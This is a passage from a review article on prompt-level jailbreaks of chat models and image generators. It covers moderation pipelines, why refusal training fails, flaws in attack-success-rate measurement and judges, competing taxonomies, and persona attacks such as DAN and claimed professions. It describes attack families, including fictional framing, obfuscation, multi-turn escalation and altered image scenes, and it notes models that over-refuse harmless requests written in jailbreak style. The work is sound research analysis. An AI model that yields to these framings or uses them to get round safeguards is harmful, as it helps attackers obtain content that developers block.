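# Prompt-level jailbreaks of chat models and image generators: the main families and how they transfer

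## How chat models and image generators refuse requests, and how failures are measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. The model may be a chat model, which answers in text, or an image generator, which makes or edits a picture from a written description. Developers of both forbid certain outputs, such as instructions for crimes or sexual pictures of real people, and enforce these bans through both training and separate filters. Users began posting ways around the bans on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by mid-2023 academic researchers were studying why these methods worked.

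*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P that asks for something the developer has trained the model to avoid. The attack is a modified prompt P′ that someone submits to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can only use the chat window, and cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or edit the earlier messages or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

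Prompt-level attacks are jailbreaks that anyone can type in ordinary language, without access to the model's internals or optimisation software. By contrast, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a program that adds a string of characters to a request and swaps pieces of the string over hundreds of steps to make an agreeable reply more probable. GCG needs access to the internals of a model, and the strings it finds tend to look like gibberish. Prompt-level attacks look like normal requests and may use a story, an assumed profession, a conversation that escalates, an implied harmful meaning, disguised wording or a slightly altered scene. The boundary is somewhat blurred because, as *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out, a language model can generate such rewordings automatically.

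Writers use the term "prompt injection" loosely, and it overlaps with jailbreaking. In the narrow sense, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model then works against that user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, prefer the broad sense and count jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection.

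### What happens to a request

When someone asks a chat model what tools they need to cut down a stop sign, a mild example from Wei and colleagues, the request enters a moderation pipeline. This is the series of checks between the user's message and the reply they see. An input filter may come first. The simplest kind matches words against a list, which is unlikely to include "stop sign". A classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, does better because it responds to meaning and can flag a request for help with vandalism however it is worded. But if the classifier receives only a single message, it misses anything the user set up earlier.

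Next comes the chat model's own refusal training. The model can use the whole conversation, up to its length limit, and its developer has trained it to decline requests like this one. If it answers anyway, an output filter can examine the reply, but how well the filter works depends heavily on what it receives along with that reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that previous classifiers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, examined outputs in isolation, which left an opening for replies that are harmful only as answers to a particular question. The new classifiers evaluate each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

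OpenAI reports a similar layering. In a September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra, it lists trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system as a whole, and offline detection, which works after the fact. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it describes safeguards that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it, and automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. Only checks across conversations are likely to catch someone who splits a request over separate chats.

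With an image generator, the harm may appear only in the finished picture, so the pipeline needs to check pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, is one of the fuller public accounts of how this works, although OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6. If a user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks for an edit that covers the politician in blood, a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse before the image model receives anything. Then a monitor checks the wording and the photograph. The monitor is a model that handles both text and pictures, and OpenAI has trained it to reason about intent and policy. If both checks pass, the image model makes the picture, and the monitor examines the result before the user gets it. For its Sora 2 video generator, OpenAI also runs audio transcripts and scene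 descriptions through safety models.

OpenAI tested the image pipeline on prompts that it designed to provoke forbidden pictures. With one of the two 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the checks missed. The results varied widely by subject. For sexual content, only 10.4% of prompts led to a safe picture and the checks blocked 89.1%, whereas for political content, 90.4% led to a safe picture and the checks blocked 9.2%. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using a fixed set of prompts and automated labels that it warns may contain errors.

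Few companies publish even this much. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* sums up its safeguards as layered guardrails with prompt and output filtering. Researchers have to guess at the rest, so the pipeline diagrams in their papers are more conjectural than they look. In 2025 Mustafa and colleagues drew a five-stage pipeline for both chat models and image generators: a rule-based input check, a step that rewrites the request to fit policy, a deeper review, the generator, and a check of the output. They say they hypothesised it. In their 2026 paper on image generators, they leave out the rewriting step and call the diagram a "conceptual abstraction". OpenAI's account of Images 2.5 has no rewriting step either. When a paper attributes an attack's success to one stage, that is usually an inference, because the attacker sees only an answer, a picture or an error message.

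### Two explanations of why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model itself, rather than its filters, might grant a request it has learned to refuse. Most later papers on jailbreaks use at least the names of these explanations.

The first is competing objectives, which arise because a chat model goes through several kinds of training with different aims. Pretraining teaches it to continue text the way its corpus would, instruction training teaches it to do as the user asks, and safety training teaches it to decline some requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request on which they conflict. One attack in the paper adds a harmless-looking demand about the form of the reply. The model complies because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun in that form, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation,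 so the model goes on to give the forbidden answer.

The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore gains abilities that no safety example covered, and when a request draws on them, it follows instructions without declining. Wei and colleagues tested this with requests written in a standard text encoding that makes words unreadable at sight. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, because it mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

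Wei and colleagues tried 30 treatments, including an unmodified control, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 3% of the unmodified requests, and Claude v1.3 to none. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and at least one attack worked on each model for every request. The strongest combined attacks remained effective on a set of 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks.

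Two of their comparisons bear on competing objectives. When they replaced the text that one attack dictates with a neutral greeting, GPT-4's rate of forbidden answers fell from 22% to 6%, or from seven of 32 requests to two, so chance could account for some of the drop. When they reversed the instructions in a different attack, the rate fell from 25% to zero, which chance is less likely to explain. This evidence is indirect because they could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, only design attacks based on the theory and find that they worked. They left attacks over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) as an open question.

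Later researchers have kept the two explanations but modified them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis about something still poorly understood, and refines them by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. But Wei and colleagues had already found in 2023 that combinations were the strongest attacks, and theirs mixed techniques from both explanations, so a successful compound attack does not cleanly favour either.

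Wei and colleagues also argued that bigger models would not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they guard, since a filter that cannot decode a message cannot flag it. Developers have moved towards the second recommendation. OpenAI's image monitor, for example, is itself a reasoning model. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges, but it attributes the improvement to new robustness training, so this result doesn't contradict the argument that scale alone is not enough.

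Developers have also changed what they count as good behaviour. In 2023 they treated refusal as the right outcome. OpenAI now reports both how safely a model handles risky requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones, which is known as over-refusal. Claude v1.3 already showed this problem in the 2023 tests, where it resisted every role-play attack but also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play framing.

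### Success rates, repeated samples and luck

The usual measure of jailbreak success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of prompts, that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model.

"Of attempts, or of prompts" hides a trap. Chat models and image generators work partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. ASR-N is the share of prompts for which at least one of N generated samples counts as a success. Mustafa and colleagues use ASR-4 for pictures: four images per prompt, and a single one that gets past the filters and shows restricted content is enough. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

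$$\text{ASR-}N = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

With p = 0.5 and N = 4, this gives 1 − 0.0625, so the success rate rises from 50% to about 94% even though the attack and the system are unchanged.

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. If half the prompts always succeed and the other half never do, the average is again 50% per sample, but ASR-4 stays at 50%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that this variation between prompts affects results in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 replies to each request at each of 49 settings of the sampling procedure. The success rate of a single reply stayed around 20% at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings grew more random. The added randomness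 gave many requests that had almost no chance of success a small one, which was enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

Small samples bring a different problem. In their 2025 paper Mustafa and colleagues report a success rate of 86.7% for one attack on ChatGPT 4o. They used 15 tasks, so this is 13 successes. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, keeps every true rate p for which 13 out of 15 would lie within 1.96 standard errors:

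$$\left|\tfrac{13}{15} - p\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{p(1-p)}{15}}.$$

Solving for p gives a range from about 62% to 96%. The same attack scored 73.3% on DeepSeek V3 (11 out of 15), with an interval from 48% to 89%, so the two scores are very weak evidence of which model is more vulnerable. The intervals also account only for sampling error. They treat the 15 tasks as a random sample of harmful requests, but the researchers took the list from an earlier study.

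### What the judge counts

This arithmetic doesn't help if the judge is wrong, or if two judges define success differently. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that scores both how willing the model is to answer and how useful its answer is. By that standard, earlier automated judges had significantly overstated success, partly because the transformations that get a request past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse.

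*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six common judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 replies in one set. People had labelled 73 of those replies as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages imply that the judge flagged 85, of which 30 were false alarms, and missed 18 of the 73. The best of the six, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attempts in that set and 5.8% in the other. The team that created JADES also built one of the two datasets, though JADES came first on both.

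The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) look far worse. The study collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under several attacks, and found that four widely used judges did little better than chance. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the replies harmful, about a fifth (the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed). The way replies were selected explains a good part of the judges' poor performance. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result covers contested replies and leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because Mu's 330 replies also excluded refusals and the judges there did much better.

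Repeated sampling can inflate an attack's measured success rate, because each extra reply gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless one by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, which is about as good as the best that Mu measured. If its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still score 19% with four samples per prompt and 92% with fifty. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar problem with Best-of-N, an automated attack that makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positives that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several positives per request instead of stopping at the first, which may be a mistake by the judge.

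### Why rates from different studies do not make a ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The higher-scoring attack got 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG got only one. If the best of 392 replies counts, an attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would score 98%. They also took 160 prompts from another group's large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and, without using any attack, sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a setting that makes its replies very random. This counted as a success on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

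The prompts also differ in whether answering them would break policy. Of ten "political activities" prompts in the same collection, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that OpenAI's policy clearly barred the model from answering, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a list is little evidence that a model is unsafe.

Using the same judge everywhere doesn't settle the matter, because a judge may err more on one system's replies than on another's. If α is the true success rate, a judge that catches a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures will on average report

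$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, the reported success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the reported rate is 60%. They also cite a published test in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. Claude Haiku's rate went from 24% to 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's went from 40% to 36%.

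Studies of multi-turn attacks also differ in how many turns they allow. An attacker who gets ten turns, or who can back up and rephrase after a refusal, has more chances than one whose conversation ends at the third message. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and avoided comparing numbers between papers when the protocols differed enough to change what the numbers estimate. Jailbreak papers often differ this much, and some don't give enough detail to tell. The main text of *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, for example, doesn't specify a judge or a limit on attempts.

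Published failure rates for image generators may both be accurate and still not be comparable. The highest success rate that Mustafa and colleagues report in 2026 is 74.47%, while OpenAI's figure for forbidden pictures that reach the user is 1.09%. The first is the worst result from a study that tested other systems with its own prompts and counted an attack as successful if any one of several samples succeeded. The second is an average over OpenAI's own test set, which includes prompts that its safeguards handle easily.

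## The 2025 classification that covers both text and images

Early classifications of jailbreaks covered only chat models. In July 2025 Mustafa and colleagues published one that also covers image generators, based on earlier papers and their own trials on commercial systems. They wanted to know what people without technical skill could do, so their tests left out attacks that depend on software.

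### Seven categories and five names

The paper has five categories for chat models. In fictional roleplay or worldbuilding, the user sets the request in an imagined world where the usual rules supposedly don't apply. In expert impersonation, the user presents the request as academic or diagnostic work. Encoding or obfuscation hides the forbidden content, for example with misspellings. Multi-turn or gradual escalation spreads the harmful intent over a conversation. Implication or sentence chaining uses sentences that look harmless individually and relies on the model not connecting them. The paper has only two categories for image generators, encoding or obfuscation and gradual escalation. Mustafa and colleagues keep the two lists separate because they think text and image attacks differ in execution, though they share principles.

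The abstract also names five techniques, and a reader would expect these to be the five chat categories. They aren't. "Fictional impersonation" merges two of the categories, and "subtle semantic edits" has no category at all. Elsewhere the paper uses still other labels, such as "lexical misdirection" and "narrative camouflage". The abstract's names are the more convenient set, and this is how they line up with the categories and with the stages of the moderation pipeline:

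| Name | Category in the body of the paper | Stage it supposedly defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional impersonation | Fictional roleplay or worldbuilding; expert impersonation (chat) | Input check and policy rewrite |
| Multi-turn escalation | Multi-turn or gradual escalation (chat and images) | Deeper review; for images, also the output check |
| Implication chaining | Implication or sentence chaining (chat) | The gap between policy rewrite and deeper review |
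| Lexical camouflage | Encoding or obfuscation (chat and images) | Input check; for images, also the output check |
| Subtle semantic edits | None; the image examples under encoding or obfuscation | Input check and output check |

The paper describes five kinds of image prompt. Three present the picture as art, lifestyle photography or educational material. Another changes what the subject is made of, and the last gives an innocent reason for something threatening in the scene. Classifying all five as obfuscation obscures how they differ from lexical camouflage. Lexical camouflage changes the words but keeps the meaning, whereas these prompts describe a slightly different scene that produces a picture much like the forbidden one. Even a filter that interpreted the wording perfectly could let such a prompt through.

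The stages in the table are as conjectural as the pipeline they come from, and three of the five chat categories depend on a rewriting step that Mustafa and colleagues later dropped. They also don't match any chat category to the model's own refusal training, where Wei and colleagues located both of their explanations. If a model answers a request framed as fiction because its training rewards following instructions, the failure happens inside the model, after the input check has passed the request.

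### Fifteen tasks, seven chat models and no named judge

For the chat models, Mustafa and colleagues took 15 tasks from the study that introduced Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless conversation and steers it towards a forbidden goal. The tasks cover misinformation (four), help with illegal activities (three), self-harm (two), pornography (two), and violence, hate speech, sexism and profanity (one each). The researchers tried three attacks: Crescendo itself, a harmful request placed among harmless ones, and a request from someone who claims to be a novelist. They tested ChatGPT 4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3, a large Qwen3 model and a Mistral model whose version the paper doesn't give. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack and the model.

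Each of the 15 tasks counts for 6.7 percentage points, so a profane rant about inflation adds as much to the score as instructions for making a toxin. The rant would do little harm, and some developers may not forbid it.

Neither the main text nor the appendix names a judge. The appendix lists the tasks, prints sample prompts and replies, and marks success or failure on each task for one of the attacks. It gives no criterion for success and no number of attempts. The researchers presumably read the replies themselves, but it is unclear whether they counted vague or useless answers as successes or retried tasks that failed at first.

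The task-by-task marks also don't match the main results. For the attack that places a harmful request among harmless ones, the main table implies 11 successes out of 15 for both Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3, but the appendix shows 13 for each. For Gemini, the main table implies 15 and the appendix shows 12. The task list and the results list also name different tasks in two places. These may be mistakes made in preparing the paper, but the discrepancies in the counts are as large as the differences between models. ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek V3 are 13 points apart in the main table but tied by the appendix's count.

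A more basic weakness is that the paper reports no control for how often the seven models would have carried out the 15 tasks if simply asked. A later benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, includes this control by sending each request plainly and then again in jailbreak form. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. Without the first figure, a reader might attribute the full 18.65% to the attacks, which is more than twice the 7.57-point increase they produced.

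The experiments also test less of the classification than the paper's scope suggests. Crescendo and the attack that places a harmful request among harmless ones both belong to gradual escalation. The authors say the novelist's request fits both fictional roleplay and expert impersonation. They didn't test encodings on chat models, and they gave up on scoring implication chaining because they found it hard to connect with the 15 tasks. The results therefore cover only three of the five chat categories and don't distinguish fictional roleplay from expert impersonation.

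Mustafa and colleagues write that expert impersonation no longer works against the most recent models, but the novelist's request succeeded on every task with two of the seven models. Both could be true if the request succeeded because of its fictional story and the claimed profession added little. To check this, the researchers would have needed to test one version of the request with only the story and another with only the profession. They also report that two role-play prompts from Reddit succeeded much less often in their tests than users had said, which is a reason to be cautious about success stories from forums.

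The image part is even less thorough. The authors announce three kinds of attack but describe five, and their captions credit the pictures to "different models". They give a success rate only for the change of material, 100%, without saying how many prompts, pictures or systems it covers. They also claim to show that conversation alone can lead an image generator to produce forbidden pictures, but all their image examples are single prompts. They acknowledge that the work is mainly qualitative and that its success rates are not comprehensive. They measured image attacks properly only in their 2026 study.

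### What other classifications sort by

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the best-known early jailbreak for ChatGPT. The user asks the model to play a character who is free of the model's rules. Mustafa and colleagues classify it as fictional roleplay, but other researchers have classified it quite differently.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 prompts from a website for sharing jailbreaks. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing technical report, then revised the scheme together until they agreed on ten patterns in three types. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but not what the user wants. Attention shifting also changes the task, for example from answering a question to continuing a text. Privilege escalation is a direct attempt to switch off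 the restrictions.

This is close to Mustafa and colleagues' approach, since both sort prompts by what the user does. But 76 of the 78 prompts, including DAN, count as pretending, so a defender learns very little from knowing that a prompt is of this type. The paper's counts imply that the pattern with the highest success rate, 93.5%, appeared in only two prompts.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, used a program to group jailbreak prompts by similarity. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The program counted the character changes needed to turn each jailbreak into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and looked for densely linked groups. It found 131 groups, about 91% of them with fewer than nine prompts. The researchers then read the 11 largest groups and named them.

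This method sorts by shared text, so a group is roughly a family of copies and adaptations. DAN and its close variants form the group called "Basic". The other groups are named for different kinds of things, such as the output ("Toxic"), the form of the reply ("Narrative") and a mixture of at least four strategies ("Advanced"). The method is good for tracking how a prompt spreads. For example, the researchers found 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. It's less good for recognising reworded attacks, and rewording can make an attack more effective. ChatGPT's November 2023 version resisted most of the collection, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

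*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) sorts a smaller unit, the tactic, which is a single trick inside a prompt. Its researchers searched logs of real chatbot conversations and kept prompts that came from flagged conversations and got a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and described 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances in nearly 17,000 prompts, which a clustering program reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics. That number depends on how similar two descriptions must be before the program merges them, so it is better read as a sign of variety than as a count of the ways to jailbreak a model.

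*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by how the prompt gets past the safeguards. Its seven families are impersonation and fiction, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Data poisoning usually means tampering with training data, but here it means corrupting the context of a conversation, including through gradual escalation. DAN combines fiction with conflicting goals.

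They tried the scheme on 1,364 mostly Italian dialogues from 48 students, who each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The attacks succeeded in 185 dialogues. Success rates for the seven families ranged from 9.4% for obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning, compared with 6.4% when students used no technique. These rates come from one small model and amateur attackers with little time, and some of the tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, have little to do with harmful content.

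### Prompts that belong to several categories

A prompt can belong to several categories. The counts for the seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues. Liu and colleagues' figures imply an average of two patterns per prompt. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found an average of 6.26 tactics per prompt in the chat logs, and 6.57 in 666 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. The difference between two and six probably comes more from how finely each scheme divides techniques than from the prompts themselves.

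The categories in Mustafa and colleagues also overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, separate how the text of an attack is built from how it reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found it. Their scheme is for prompt injection in the narrow sense and excludes collections of plain jailbreaks, but the distinction is useful here too. Fictional roleplay and obfuscation describe the text, while gradual escalation describes its delivery over several turns. An ordinary attack that tells a story in disguised wording over five turns could therefore fall into three of Mustafa and colleagues' categories.

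Their escalation category also includes attacks that aren't conversations. For image generators, it includes a program that repeatedly revises a prompt until one version works on its own. For chat models, it includes many-shot jailbreaking, which the paper describes as a series of safe prompts followed by an unsafe one. Giarrusso and colleagues instead describe it as many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which can all fit in one prompt.

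Sorting by mechanism doesn't remove the overlaps. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, a harmful request among harmless ones could fit two families, because the cognitive overload family has a technique that combines innocent and deceptive aims, and the conflicting goals family has one that combines legitimate and harmful aims. Liu and colleagues classify asking a model to continue a text as attention shifting, but Giarrusso and colleagues place it under conflicting goals and note that it overlaps with cognitive overload.

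Researchers classify attacks that combine techniques in several ways. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) adds an entry for "hybrid strategies", and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* has a category of mixed attacks. If most real prompts are combinations, such a category will hold most of them. The MLCommons benchmark puts each attack in one category, based on its dominant mechanism, and classifies the type of harm separately. This makes results easy to tabulate, but it attributes a success to one mechanism when another may have caused it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) labels every attack by both its target and its technique.

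Allowing several labels per prompt keeps the most information, but it still doesn't show which technique worked. Liu and colleagues found that privilege escalation did especially well, but most of those prompts also used pretending, and they suggest that the added complexity may have helped. Only tests that add or remove one technique at a time can separate these effects. Wei and colleagues ran such tests for two of their attacks.

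### Sorting by what the user does or by why the model fails

Mustafa and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by the user's strategy because they wanted a scheme accessible to practitioners that shows how attackers write prompts, whatever the technical cause of the failure. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* argues that jailbreaks should instead be sorted by the weakness they exploit, since how a prompt is written reveals little about that weakness.

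That paper sorts attacks by cause. It keeps two causes from Wei and colleagues, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and adds another, lack of robustness. This applies where safety training covered harmful requests but included too few examples for the model to keep refusing when someone changes the wording slightly.

A scheme like this could help a developer decide what to repair. If safety training never covered a kind of text, adding examples of it is an obvious remedy. If two objectives conflict, more examples may not be enough, because the developer still has to decide which objective should take priority and when. But nobody can tell from the prompt alone why it worked. The scheme classifies a harmful request presented as an educational question under competing objectives, but a model might also answer it because its safety training contained few such requests. Outsiders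 can't inspect a commercial model's training data to find out.

The user's strategy is at least visible in the text, so people can collect examples and train models on them. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used its tactics to create 262,000 training examples, including harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks so that a model doesn't learn to refuse the style itself. That precaution seems justified, because three of the eight models in the MLCommons tests gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that some models may refuse prompts because they have the form of a jailbreak, regardless of what is requested. Such a model would score well on a benchmark but also refuse legitimate requests from novelists. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks are close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games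 and stories, so a detector can't safely treat role-play alone as a warning sign.

*Guarding the Guardrails* tests more directly whether a classification helps defenders. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the classification and 78.0% with it. With the classification, it recognised 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed two it had previously recognised, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

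But all 91 dialogues were attacks, so the test couldn't show how often the detector would have flagged innocent users. A detector that had simply become more likely to flag any dialogue would have improved in the same way. When GPT-5 had to name the techniques, the share of correct families it found rose only from 22% to 26%, which suggests that the list did more to make it flag dialogues than to help it recognise particular strategies. The researchers also didn't test a rival classification, so the result doesn't show whether classifying by mechanism works better than classifying by user strategy, or whether either works better than a plain list of examples.

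The best scheme depends on what a defender wants to do with it. *BELLS-O* (2026) classifies jailbreaks to test detectors, so it leaves out attacks that a program has tailored to one target model. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticises earlier schemes for sorting by form or method, and instead sorts harmful prompts by the type of cyberattack they would assist, such as phishing. That may help a security team judge the potential harm, but it doesn't explain why a model failed to refuse.

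The five techniques that Mustafa and colleagues name differ in how much material a check has to cover, which is useful to someone choosing safeguards. Fictional impersonation can fit into one message, so checking that message is enough if the check can distinguish a pretext from a real purpose. Lexical camouflage can also fit into one message, but a list of forbidden words won't catch it. Implication chaining requires checking sentences together, and multi-turn escalation requires checking the whole conversation. With subtle semantic edits, the request may look acceptable no matter how careful the check is, and the harm may become visible only in the finished picture.

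## Fictional roles and claimed professions, tested with a novelist's request

A crime novelist, a bank's fraud team and a con artist may all want to know how scammers win a victim's trust. If all three type the same question with the same explanation, a chat model receives the same text and cannot check who wrote it. The model will refuse the novelist and the bank if it ignores the explanation, but accepting it means helping the con artist too.

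Role-play raises a similar problem because playing a part on request is a normal use of a chat model, and some developers train for it. A harmful request framed as role-play is therefore a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

### Three kinds of frame

The name "fictional impersonation" covers three techniques. The user can tell the model to play a character, often an AI without rules. The user can claim a role, such as researcher or police trainer. Or the user can place the forbidden content in a story without giving the model or the user a role. Giarrusso and colleagues call these role play, benign context framing and fictional framing, though benign context framing depends more on the stated purpose than on the user's claimed job.

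In a contest where students attacked a small Italian model, role play was the technique that appeared most often in combined attacks, with 331 uses. In 240 of those, the character was an AI. Benign context framing was the technique students most often used alone, and the only one to contribute to at least one success on each of the nine tasks. Attacks with any of the three frames succeeded in 105 of 696 dialogues (15.1%), compared with 6.4% when students used no technique. The students chose their own methods, so the groups may differ in other ways.

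A defender can see an order to play a lawless AI in the text, and such an order has few innocent uses, whereas a claimed profession may be true.

### From "Do Anything Now" to personas written by software

Users were already sharing DAN prompts when researchers began to study assigned characters systematically in 2023. Deshpande and colleagues found that ChatGPT struggled to keep to ethical guidelines when it had a persona, and Shah and colleagues had language models write the personas (both cited by Mustafa and colleagues). GUARD, a 2024 system, used several role-playing models together to write jailbreaks.

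Developers have since dealt with most of the old templates. The best recent evidence is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which applied six fixed transformations, including a DAN-style role-play, to each of 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 with Claude Fable 5.

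That is a success rate of 0.17% and 0.04% for the six transformations together. The role-play template accounts for a sixth of the attempts, so even if it had produced every success, its own rate would be at most 1.0% and 0.2%. Weaker models are more vulnerable. DAN prompts, for example, succeeded in seven of 22 dialogues with the Italian model.

### Why a model may answer a request it would normally refuse

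Two 2026 studies examined the internal activity of open-weight models for an explanation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and recorded the average internal activity for each. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles close to a chatbot's usual manner, such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default behaviour lay near the chatbot end. Pushing the activity away from that end made the models take on other identities more readily, while keeping it within a normal range made them more resistant to persona jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

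This is a plausible account of DAN, which replaces the assistant with another character. It fits claimed professions less well, because a user who says they are a novelist leaves the model in its usual role. Even a model that plays a consultant hasn't moved far along the axis.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four professional frames for harmful requests (academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis) and tested them on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without the frames, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. With them, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%. For three of the models, the framed version also left out a standard system message, which may explain some of the drop. A reply that isn't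 a refusal may also be harmless.

To see what the frames changed, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They subtracted the models' average internal state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Call this difference **r** for plain requests and **δ** for framed ones. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

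$$\rho = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}.$$

The score is 1 if the frame leaves the contrast between harmful and harmless as strong as before along the same direction, and 0 if none of that contrast remains along it.

On one benchmark, for requests where the frame had removed the refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the reply begins. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but much less of that distinction reached the start of the reply. When the model refused despite the frame, the score at that point was 0.26 to 0.30.

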